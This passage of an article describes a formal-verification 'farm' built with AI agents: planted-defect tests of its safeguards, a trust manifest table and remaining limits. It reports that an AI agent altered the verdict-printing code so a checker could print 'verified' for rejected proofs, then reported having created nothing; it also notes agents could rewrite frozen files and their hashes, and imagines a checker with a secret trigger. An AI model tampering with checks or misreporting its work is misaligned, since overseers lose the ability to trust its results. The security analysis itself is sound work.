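Philipp also planted defects in the farm to see which safeguard would stop each one. The verified checker for yes-or-no formulas rejected all five spurious proofs, and the verified program that compares Verus's translations with its queries stopped all 39 attempts to get past it.

The tools that enforce the farm's rules missed 14 of 17 planted defects. These included tests that checked nothing, hidden skipped proofs and changes to frozen specifications. The most serious was a small change to the code that prints the verdict. With it, a checker could print "verified" for a proof it had rejected, although its exit code still showed the rejection. The altered checker passed verification, the scan for skipped proofs and the test suites.

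An AI agent had made that change. Philipp first asked agents to attack the farm on their own, but their safety guardrails blocked or stopped the work. One agent had already altered the verdict code, yet it reported at the end that it had created nothing. Anyone who supervises such agents should inspect the files rather than rely on the agents' reports.

The farm now freezes every file of trusted output code by its hash, and its repaired tools stop all the planted defects. Philipp points out that the agents wrote the repairs for these defects, so the next variant might still get through. The safeguards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that found an unguarded way to write files could change both a frozen file and the hash that protects it. Moving the safeguards to an account that the agents cannot reach would close this gap. Philipp leaves that to future work,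 but a laboratory that copies the design should do it first.

### A trust manifest to copy

The farm never reports "verified" without a trust manifest. The table condenses the main entries and adds the evidence that Philipp gives for each.

| Still trusted | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle's kernel, code generator and compilers | The reference checkers depend on them | The fast checkers use a different compiler |
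| Verus front end and Rust compiler | The fast checkers depend on them | The reference checkers use neither |
| Verus's standard library | z3 judged its proofs | Farm certified 95.9% of the proof obligations; 87 remain |
| Parsers for Verus's queries | No proof covers them | Two versions agree on all files tested |
| Parser for bit-level queries | It has no proof and no second version | Review and mutants |
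| Link between the Isabelle theorem and the SMT-LIB standard | Part of the argument is not machine-checked | Written argument |
| Expansion of answer-set programs, a kind of logic program, before solving | Certificates start after this stage | None |
| Specifications | No tool can confirm their meaning | Human review, counterexamples and tests |
| Tools that enforce the rules | They are ordinary code | Planted defects |

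The link to the SMT-LIB standard is easy to leave out of such a list because it is a step in an argument, not a program. The empty evidence entry is also useful because it shows readers where to start asking questions. A program compares the skipped proofs in the code with those listed in the manifest and fails if they differ. A similar comparison would probably have exposed the libcrux module whose proofs Cryspen's build accepted without checking.

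Nobody outside the agents' environment has signed the manifest or tied it to the hash of a particular binary, so readers cannot be sure that it describes the program they are running. The laboratory with the braking network could write a similar table and sign it together with H and the verdict. One row would have to name the software and hardware whose rounding the proof assumes.

### Limits that remain

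All the agents came from one model family. Separate agents wrote the two kinds of checker, but those who wrote the fast ones read the Isabelle definitions first. Philipp acknowledges that this separation does not make their errors independent. The risk of shared errors is smaller for proofs, because Isabelle and Verus check them with different software. The specifications, the unproved parsers and the reviews have no similar protection. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one checker in each pair. That would probably help but would not remove the problem, since Ron and colleagues found identical failures in programs from different companies' models.

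The specifications are the other limit. Freezing a specification prevents later tampering, but the frozen specification may be wrong, or correct but too weak. A checker could reject valid proofs whenever it met a secret trigger, or copy its input to somebody else, and still satisfy a specification that requires only soundness. Philipp did not build such a checker, but none of the farm's automatic safeguards checks for one. Somebody has to notice the gap while reading the specification and add a requirement, for example that the checker must accept every valid certificate.

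Tests can help people judge a specification. Isabelle computed every solution of 615 small answer-set programs directly from the specification, and the results always matched those of an existing solver. Such agreement makes a misunderstanding less likely, but it cannot reveal a requirement that is missing from both the specification and the solver.
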